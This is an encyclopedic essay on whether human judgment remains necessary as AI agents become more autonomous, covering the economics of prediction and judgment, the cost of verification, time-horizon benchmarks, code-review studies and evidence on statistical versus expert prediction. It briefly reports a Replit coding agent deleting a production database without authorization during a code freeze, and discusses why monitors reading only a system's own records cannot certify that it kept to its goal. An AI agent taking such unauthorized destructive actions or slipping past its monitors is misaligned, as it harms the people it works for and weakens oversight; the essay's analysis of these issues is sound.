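# Whether human judgment remains necessary as AI systems grow more autonomous

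## What it means to delegate a judgment to a machine

Delegating to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system act or decide for a person or institution that keeps the authority to set the purpose. Software has long filtered spam and refused card payments for banks without anyone reviewing each case. In the 2020s, the delegated tasks became longer. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal without approval at each step, can now write and test a program for hours without human intervention. In doing so, it makes decisions that people used to make, such as what the goal means in practice, when a result is good enough and which risks are acceptable.

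Most delegation still leaves a person somewhere in the process. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to show how fast the demand for review has grown. Under full delegation, no person would set the direction, review the work or authorize the result. People disagree about whether to delegate that much. The newsletter *AI #197* (thezvi, 2026) reported that many people had recently declared themselves against "handoverism", the view that humanity should hand the future over to AI, and that many had also realized how strong the pressure toward a handover will be.

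### Prediction and judgment

Economists use the word "judgment" in a narrow sense that helps show what a machine takes over and what it leaves to people. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information. Weather forecasts are predictions, as is a program's guess that a photograph shows a certain face. The paper argues that recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction. Judgment is the work of finding out how good or bad each possible action would be in each possible situation.

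In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ). A prediction improves the person's estimate of how likely each state is. Textbooks treat the payoff function u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues argue that a person has to discover it, which takes time and effort.

Their example is card fraud. A bank sees a payment and must approve or decline it. If the bank knew for certain that the payment was honest, or that it was fraudulent, it would have nothing to weigh. Since it does not know, it needs to say how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let p be the chance of fraud, L the loss from a fraudulent payment that goes through, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving then costs p × L on average, and declining costs (1 − p) × C. The bank should decline when

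p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (L + C).

Suppose a bank loses L = $500 when it approves a fraudulent payment and C = $50 when it declines a legitimate one. Declining then has the lower expected cost when the chance of fraud is above 50/550, or about 9%. If C is $100 instead, the threshold rises to 100/600, or about 17%. If the bank's software rates a payment at a 12% chance of fraud, approving it has an expected cost of $60. Declining it has an expected cost of $44 if C is $50 and $88 if C is $100, so the bank declines the payment in the first case and approves it in the second. The software estimates the chance of fraud, but someone must supply L and C before the bank can use that estimate to make a decision.

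L is mostly bookkeeping. C is harder. Part of it is also a prediction, since software can estimate from past records how often customers close their accounts after a refusal and what an account is worth. But when a customer's card fails at a pharmacy counter and she needs the medicine that evening, her trouble costs the bank little or nothing, so it is left out of the sum unless somebody decides that it counts. Even after the software has made every factual estimate, somebody still has to decide whose losses to include and how much weight to give them.

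Agrawal and colleagues find the same split in radiology. A program might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to do a biopsy depends on how much harm a needless biopsy or a missed cancer would do. Somebody must weigh these harms, but Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether it should be the radiologist or a doctor later in the process.

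It also doesn't show that the somebody must be human. Agrawal and colleagues state in a footnote their assumption that only humans can do judgment. Their reason is that, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments, an AI had no way to work out a person's utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much the person values them). That claim is about the technology of 2019, so it may be out of date.

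In the wider debate, judgment has to cover a little more than payoffs. It means deciding what matters, how much it matters, and what to do when the facts are uncertain. Evaluative judgment means deciding whether a piece of work, a result or a goal is good enough, and by what standard. The bank might exercise it about once a quarter, when it reviews whether its fraud system is working well enough. An agent on a long task needs it constantly, for example to decide whether a test is thorough enough or a draft is finished, and usually nobody has specified an L and a C for it.

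### Four stages of automation

Automation rarely takes over a whole task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and acting. A machine can take over each stage to varying degrees.

In the payment example, gathering means collecting the amount, the place, the time and the cardholder's past purchases. Analysis turns these into p. Choosing means comparing p with the threshold, and acting means blocking the payment and messaging the customer. A card network can do all four before the customer puts her wallet away. This is still not full delegation, because people at the bank chose L and C months earlier and can change them. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for a point where outside information or a human-authorized standard enters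 an autonomous system. They note that an anchor can move from the time of operation to the time of design, as it did when the bank set L and C in advance.

The bank could also stop the machine after the second stage and have a clerk decide the doubtful payments. This would improve those decisions only if the clerk knows something that the threshold leaves out. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and in this case the clerk would be looking at scores instead of payments.

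This scheme fits agents less well. An agent with an open-ended job goes through all four stages repeatedly, each time making choices that nobody weighed in advance. Even where people have set a limit beforehand, the agent has to apply it. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database without authorization during a freeze on code changes.

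### Three questions that the debate runs together

Whether a machine can make a decision well is a matter of performance. The bank's system does so if about 12% of the payments it rates as 12% likely to be fraudulent turn out to be fraudulent, and if the bank loses less money overall than it did when clerks made the decisions.

A system can decide well without people being able to know that it does. The bank learns about fraud it let through because cardholders complain, but it learns much less about the honest payments it refused, because a blocked payment has no outcome that would show whether it was fraudulent. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only those records must give both runs the same verdict and will be wrong about one. Adding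 more monitors that read the same records does not help. Their example is a bibliography, where an invented reference can have authors, a title, a journal and a year like a real one, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. By the count they give for the first part of 2026, roughly one in 277 biomedical papers cited a nonexistent work. Verifying an output therefore requires reference information, meaning facts or standards from outside the system's own output and records. The proof does not require this information to come from a person, so a library database can supply it.

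Even if a machine decides well and everyone can see that it does, whether it *should* make the decision depends on authority and responsibility. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Li and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument. A more accurate chatbot would have spared the passenger some trouble, but it still could not have been held responsible for its promises.

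Li and colleagues call human judgment "an ineliminable structural requirement", but their theorems don't prove this. The theorems concern what a monitor can certify. The conclusion about humans rests on the decision to consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, in which people or institutions have the authority to set and revise goals. Li and colleagues say outright that who may revise the goal is a normative question. Someone who rejects their starting point can therefore accept the theorems without accepting the conclusion about humans.

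The sentence "This decision cannot be delegated" is ambiguous. It may mean that delegation is impossible because no machine can do the job, that it is unsafe because a machine might do the job well but nobody can yet tell, or that it is wrong however well the machine does the job. A more capable model is evidence against the claim that delegation is impossible, and better methods of checking would weaken the claim that it is unsafe, but neither has much bearing on whether it is wrong.

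### How autonomous AI agents are at the end of 2026

The usual measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker run by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon reflects task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

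Task length is a sensible measure because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Li and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.95 an agent can take 13 steps before its chance of finishing without an error drops below one half. At p = 0.99, the same formula gives 68 steps. Small gains in reliability make much longer tasks feasible, though real agents also notice and fix some of their mistakes.

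By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were no longer adequate for measuring the best models, and the tracker carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

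The trend in time horizons is more robust than the 40-hour estimate itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however one treats the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applied to the new suite, a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 hours to 92. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the machine hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

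A bigger reservation is that the tasks behind METR's tracker are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can score. The human experts whose times set the benchmark are as new to the tasks as a new hire would be, so they probably take longer than someone who knows the project. In its November update, METR tried some tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

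Figures from real work are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that OpenAI's agents have even odds of completing a task that would take a person a few hours, perhaps a tenth of a working week or less. The two measures of human time don't match exactly, since OpenAI presumably has its own researchers in mind. Still, Naam has a case when he argues, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that extrapolations from benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do with messy research work. His argument concerns the agents' current level and forecasts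 that run ahead of it. OpenAI's agents have still improved, from 23% and 13% in March on the same two groups of tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, where METR spent some weeks reviewing internal data, also described research that advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough also depends on how the output is used. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI forecasts, argues that this rate is transformative when a person checks the output and keeps only the good results, but a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer. It puts the rate needed for autonomous commercial use somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. METR found that on tasks of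 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. A user who can't tell in advance which group a task belongs to has to check all the output.

### Four positions

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb come close to the view that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines improve. That view treats delegating judgment as impossible, at least with the machines we have. A rival view holds that machines will come to judge better than people and that people should then let them decide, so "cannot be delegated" will eventually be false in every sense. Others would keep some decisions human even where machines make them better, and by "cannot" they mean that delegation would be wrong. One of them is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can.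 Still others think delegation is unsafe for now and should wait until people can justify relying on the machine, which leaves open what happens later.

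## The view that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines improve

The economic case for human judgment is that it complements AI and will therefore become more valuable as AI becomes cheaper. Two goods are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. Cheap flights to an island, for example, fill its hotels. If nobody can build hotels quickly, room prices rise, and some of what travelers save on the flight goes to the hotel owners. The ferry to the same island is a substitute for the flight, so it loses passengers when flights get cheaper.

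### Judgment as a complement to prediction

Agrawal and colleagues model a person who chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. Judgment here means working out the risky action's payoff in each situation. Much of that effort is wasted if the person can't tell which situation holds, so better predictions make it more worthwhile. They conclude that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult.

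The effect of better prediction also depends on whether the right action is obvious once people know the facts. It is obvious for the bank handling card payments, but a patient with a perfect diagnosis may still have to choose between an operation and a course of drugs. Better prediction can therefore make judgment more valuable in the clinic and less valuable at the bank.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, split judgment into two skills. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be improved. Payoff judgment is the ability to know what to do in a given situation.

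To model opportunity judgment, they imagine a designer who improves a product step by step. Each time, she spots a further improvement with probability γ, and each improvement brings a net benefit M. She stops when she fails to spot one. The expected value V of the whole process satisfies V = γ(M + V), which gives

V = γM / (1 − γ).

If M is $1,000, a designer with γ = 0.5 can expect to create $1,000 of value, and one with γ = 0.9 can expect to create $9,000. If design software doubles M, the weaker designer gains $1,000 and the stronger one gains $9,000, so the software adds the most value to the work of people who were already good at seeing what to do next.

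Payoff judgment is less certain to become more valuable. If a doctor's diagnoses are right 70% of the time, the right treatment is worth 100, the wrong one costs 50, and she always knows how to treat what she has diagnosed, her work is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 per patient. Software that raises her accuracy to 90% raises that value to 85, a gain of 30. A doctor who knows a treatment for only half of her diagnoses gains 15. But software also leads doctors to put in less effort. If they relax so much that accuracy falls below its original level, knowing what to do with a diagnosis is worth less than before.

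Agrawal and colleagues also predict that full automation may become less likely as the tools improve. To automate a process, a firm must specify the judgment in advance, and the better the tool, the more the firm loses by leaving out a person who could adapt that judgment. This prediction depends on who supplies the judgment. In the designer example, they assume that the software leaves γ unchanged, which is reasonable for drafting software, but they acknowledge that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment itself.

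### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect agents to take over both kinds. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability.) They think verification will be the scarce input because it takes human time. A manager who can recognize good work may still have no time to look at the output of a hundred agents.

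Their model ranks all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and gives each task two costs. The cost to automate is

c_A = i / K,

where i is the task's difficulty, between 0 and 1, and K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. A machine is worth using when c_A is below the human wage w. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S,

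where t is how long it takes for the truth about an output to emerge and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment can take years to prove good or bad. A firm can afford to check a task when c_H is below its checking budget B.

The "Measurability Gap" is the share of tasks that are worth automating minus the share that people can afford to check. These two conditions sort tasks into four regimes. The table below shows the model's regimes with invented numbers for an economy of 100 equally common tasks, of which 60 are worth automating, 50 are affordable to check, and 40 are both.

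| Regime | Worth automating? | Affordable to check? | Tasks now | Tasks after K doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | 40 | 50 |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | 20 | 50 |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | 30 | 0 |

At the start the gap is 60 − 50 = 10 tasks, but machines do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to check, because people still do 10 of the checkable ones. The size of the Runaway Risk Zone therefore measures danger better than the gap does, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge. After K doubles, all 100 tasks are worth automating and the gap is 50. Verified machine work grows from 40 tasks to 50, but its share of all machine work falls from two thirds to one half.

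Firms use machines in the Runaway Risk Zone because they save the wage immediately, while much of the later damage falls on other people. Catalini and colleagues mention a codebase that passes every functional test and contains a deep security flaw. They write the volume of such output as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of machine labor, s is the verified share of it, and τ is how closely the agents keep to what people intended, from 0 to 1. With τ at 0.9 and L at 100, the table's starting position gives X = 0.1 × 1/3 × 100, or about 3.3. Doubling K also doubles L in their model, so X becomes 0.1 × 1/2 × 200 = 10. Harmful output triples although the agents are no worse than before.

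Two of these results follow from the equations. As K grows, machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task, and verified machine work can never exceed what people can afford to check. The drift toward unverified output requires further assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of K as given. In their model, K lowers the cost of automating but does not affect the cost of verifying, so more computing power widens the gap unless something else makes checking cheaper. They acknowledge that better monitoring tools could shorten t and that practice could raise S.

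The formula for c_H also counts waiting time as work. An output whose quality takes a year to become clear costs 365 times as much to verify as one that takes a day, even if the reviewer spends an hour on each. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that the reviewer is accountable for the outcome the whole time. That argument is more convincing for an auditor who signs her name than for a colleague who glances at some code.

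They also count a check as machine work once a program can carry it out, so running a software test is execution and not verification. Human verification is whatever remains. This remainder therefore needs people partly by definition, and the model cannot predict how large it will be.

### The limit that review puts on speed

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how a slow step limits a whole process. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

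1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Consider a job that takes 90 hours of programming and 10 hours of human review. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours. It is about 5.3 times faster overall, and review now takes 53% of the time, up from 10%. Even if the programming took no time at all, the 10 hours of review would remain, so the job can never become more than ten times faster.

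The same calculation shows why skill at reviewing becomes more valuable. Before the change, a reviewer who took 10% less time saved one hour of a 100-hour job, or 1%. Afterward, she saves one hour of a 19-hour job, or about 5%. If programming becomes a hundred times faster, she saves about 9%.

Catalini and colleagues call verification the weak link even in an economy where AI does 99% of the execution. But by Amdahl's law, a job in which human review takes 1% of the original time can still become up to a hundred times faster. That limit holds only if people still review every job, and a firm that wants to go faster can review less.

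### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

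Developers started using AI tools at different times. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use did not change. Their estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

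Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier level. The preferred estimate of AI's own contribution is 1.46 times. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People did not get faster at the reviews they still did. A pull request labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from its first human review to merging than a comparable one by the same author.

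He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, since a lenient reviewer merges more. The reversal rate is better evidence, but it misses faults that surface late and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Total human review rose even though the percentages fell, which supports the economic argument. Since 68% of a volume 3.1 times as large still had human review, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. The number of reviews with a written comment was about 1.7 times as high. Cheaper code did raise the demand for review, consistent with the theory, but the company used much less human review for each change and met most of the demand with software and quick approvals.

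### Checking by machine

If software can write code, it can probably review it too, and then review would no longer be the scarce input. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had already got past the existing checks, so the estimate measures what an automated reviewer adds to those checks and is little guide to how many bugs it would find in ordinary code.

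Catalini and colleagues reply that a machine checker tends to share the blind spots of the machine it checks. In their model, firms that replace human checkers with AI appear to verify more of their output while their agents drift further from what people intended. They assume this effect is large but do not measure it. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) cites Kohli's measurement that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes on the tasks tested. As a rough illustration, if each judge missed one error in five, nine independent judges would all miss the same error about once in two million cases, while two would both miss it once in 25.

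Automated review has not clearly removed the bottleneck either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares pull requests that GitHub's Copilot reviewed with ones it did not. With a Copilot review, human-written changes merged about 4% more often and bot-written changes about 21% less often. The bots' changes may simply have been worse, but automated review still gave little help with machine-written code, where firms most need it.

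Hill argues that cheap evaluation can create work for people as well as save it. Suppose a firm's staff used to check a tenth of its 10,000 monthly transactions, or 1,000 cases. If software checks all of them and refers 5% to staff, they review 500 cases, but if it refers 15%, they review 1,500. Someone also has to choose the criteria and decide whether a good score justifies acting. Hill presents increased use of evaluation as a hypothesis for research, so nobody yet knows which outcome is more common.

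The objection is strongest where a machine can check work against something outside itself. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI to discover mathematical proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In such fields the need for human checkers may well shrink. The reply about shared blind spots is stronger where one model reads another's work and judges whether it looks right.

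### Skipping the check

Human judgment can be scarce and valuable without anyone paying for it. Suppose a check costs $200 and would prevent an error that has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1,000, so the check is worth making. But if the firm would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $100 and it saves money by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defense.

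Experts can also become too expensive to use as checkers. In the formula for c_H, a checker with twice the experience needs half the time, but if she is paid 2.8 times as much, each check costs about 40% more. Catalini and colleagues think this could happen in the most demanding fields, where the best checkers are scarce.

The evidence on how often programmers skip review is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects closed most pull requests without explicit review when a person had worked with AI to make them. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing unreviewed, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Both findings can be true if a minority of projects handle a large share of the AI-assisted changes, since *On Autopilot?* counts pull requests and the other figure describes the median project.

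*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That difference disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

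Skipping a review can be reasonable. In projects that merge unreviewed work, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that 69% of agents' changes to tests went through without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes did. These projects seem to save their reviewers for the riskier changes. To do this well, a firm has to know where its system is weak. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) points out that a single benchmark score hides these weaknesses, and wants AI providers to report performance separately for each category of task.

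Catalini and colleagues propose making firms pay for the damage caused by skipped checks, through strict liability or compulsory insurance. In the $200 example, a firm that has to cover the full $100,000 has a reason to buy the check. The need for such rules weakens the view as a forecast. Human judgment may be worth more to society as machines improve, but the people who exercise it will earn more only if someone has a reason to pay them.

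### Value and employment

Even where firms do pay for judgment, they may need fewer people. In the 100-hour job, AI reduces the human part to 10 hours. Review takes up more than half of that time, and reviewers may earn more per hour, but total human hours stay the same only if the firm takes on ten times as many jobs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, volume grew 3.1 times.

The gains may also go to a small group. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect AI to narrow pay differences at first, by replacing skills in which workers differed, and to widen them later, as differences in judgment matter more. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, trace wage inequality to the concentration of workers in a narrow set of tasks, and find that better AI tools can raise productivity while inequality either rises or falls. Catalini and colleagues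 think that the people best at checking machines' work may end up in a few firms rich enough to insure it.

Defenders of the view can answer that it is not a claim about the number of jobs. Workers can also receive a smaller share of income without being paid less. Catalini and colleagues describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually do every task that growth depends on. Total wages in the model are at least as high as before, but labor's share of the economy falls toward zero. Catalini and colleagues object that unverified machine work would use up resources without producing anything people want, so growth would still depend on human checkers. Their objection fails if machines learn to do the remaining checking reliably. Firms would then have no more reason to pay extra for human judgment than for any other work a machine can do.

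## The view that machines will judge better and people should step aside

Psychologists had evidence that a mechanical rule could replace part of an expert's judgment decades before anyone built an AI agent. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of drawing a conclusion from the same facts. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, somebody puts the facts into an equation. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, and in nearly all of them the equation did at least as well as the expert. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), credits the book with stimulating much further research. He describes one typical task, which was to predict from test scores how professors would rate students who had just earned a PhD.

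Later reviews confirmed the pattern. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (1996), covered 136 studies and found that equations almost never did worse than experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The average advantage is modest, but experts are expensive and an equation costs almost nothing to run, so even equal accuracy is an argument for using the equation.

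### Why a crude formula can outperform an expert

Statisticians normally fit a formula to past cases, giving each fact the weight that makes the total predict the outcome most closely. Dawes calls a formula "improper" if its weights are chosen any other way, such as by counting every fact equally. He presents evidence that even improper formulas predict better than clinical intuition when the facts and the outcome are numbers.

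A simple formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts the results for 42 couples. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The formula got 40 couples right, while a person who called every couple happy would have got 30 right. The sample is tiny, though later small studies had similar results.

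Equal weights work because fitted weights partly reflect chance features of the sample. If two of the 42 couples had argued constantly and stayed cheerful, a fitted formula would have given arguments too little weight and repeated that error with new couples. In a passage Cook quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concludes that formulas with equal weights are often superior to fitted ones.

Experts also weigh the same kind of evidence differently from case to case. A psychologist may rely heavily on a test score for one patient and, after a striking interview, almost ignore the score for the next. Kuncel (2013), summarizing earlier reviews, finds that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. This suggests that the psychologist should interview the patient and record her observations, then let a formula reach the conclusion. The philosophers Bishop and Trout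 go further. They think experts should sometimes hand their cases to a smart eight-year-old with a simple formula and accept the child's answer, though they add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

Meehl allowed an exception for cases where someone knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the movies on Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should overrule it. The exception helps only if experts can recognize such facts and don't often mistake ordinary ones for them. Experiments in which people and AI decide together can test whether experts do this well enough.

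### Noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) is about this kind of inconsistency. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. According to Mullainathan, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

The book describes a study at an insurance company in which underwriters independently priced the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. At that difference, two quotes averaging $1,000 would be $725 and $1,275.

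A standard formula shows how much this costs in accuracy:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right price is $1,000. Underwriters whose quotes average exactly that, with a standard deviation of $500, have a mean squared error of 250,000. A formula that always quotes $1,200 has a mean squared error of 40,000. It overcharges every customer and is still far more accurate by this measure.

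Noise also explains why a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments often predicts the outcome better than the expert does, a finding Dawes discusses. The formula keeps the expert's usual policy but leaves out the day-to-day variation.

Language models don't get this advantage automatically. They usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce two different answers. A firm can reduce this variation by asking the question many times and averaging the answers, but new tests are needed to show whether the evidence for simple equations also applies to AI agents.

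### The bail study

The decision to release or jail a defendant before trial is a demanding test of this view because it depends on a forecast and the stakes are high. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on facts such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, but not race. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the model predicted missed court dates, which the study counts as crime.

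In one simulation, following the model would have reduced crime in this sense by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime would have fallen too, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

These figures depend partly on what would have happened if judges had decided differently. If a judge jails a man, nobody can find out whether he would have come back to court. The records show outcomes only for people whom judges released, and judges didn't choose those people at random. A judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he threatened a witness in the hallway. A model given only his record would predict that he would behave like other men with clean records.

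Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using differences between judges. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 of those 80 miss court. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 the model ranks as riskiest, and count how many of the other 80 missed court. If 12 did, the model did better than the strict judge with the same number of people in jail. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the lenient judge released all 90.

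The method provides no evidence about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, so the researchers had to make assumptions based on similar people who went free. They report that the potential gains remain large after accounting for such concerns. But the result is a simulation, and no court acted on it.

Other tools have shown a smaller advantage. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted with 62% accuracy who would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS, a widely used risk score, reached 65%. A repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same result, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each guess whether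 they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, so the comparison without it is probably closer to a real court.

### Chess teams of people and engines

A person may still improve the decisions of a machine that is better overall. Chess players tested this for about two decades. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs using ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters to win it. Kasparov attributed their win to how skillfully they directed their programs and compared the suggestions.

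A person can improve the play of a stronger chess engine by being right more often than wrong when overruling it. Early engines made errors that good players could recognize, for example in blocked positions where nothing decisive happened within the moves the engine could search. As engines improved, these errors became rarer and harder to spot, and a larger share of overrides made the move worse. By the late 2010s the human contribution was negligible. In correspondence chess, which allows engines, nearly all games between top players now end in draws.

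Chess ratings indicate how far apart people and engines now are. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. The best engines are rated roughly 700 points above the highest rating any person has reached, although the two come from separate rating pools. At d = 700, the person can expect fewer than 2 points from 100 games.

The history of chess is a reason not to assume that human contributions will last. If a doctor working with a program outperforms the program alone today, that is weak evidence that the doctor will still help in ten years. But other fields may not develop as chess did. The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. A bail program can't compare the results of releasing and jailing the same defendant, and a program that edits novels has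 only people's opinions to learn from. Without a clear measure of success, it is also hard to tell when the person has stopped helping.

### The case for full automation

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, want machines to take over this kind of work too. In its launch statement, quoted in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, the company promises to cover long tasks "that lack clear criteria for success". The founders' case is mainly economic, but whether AI systems can learn to judge such work is an open empirical question.

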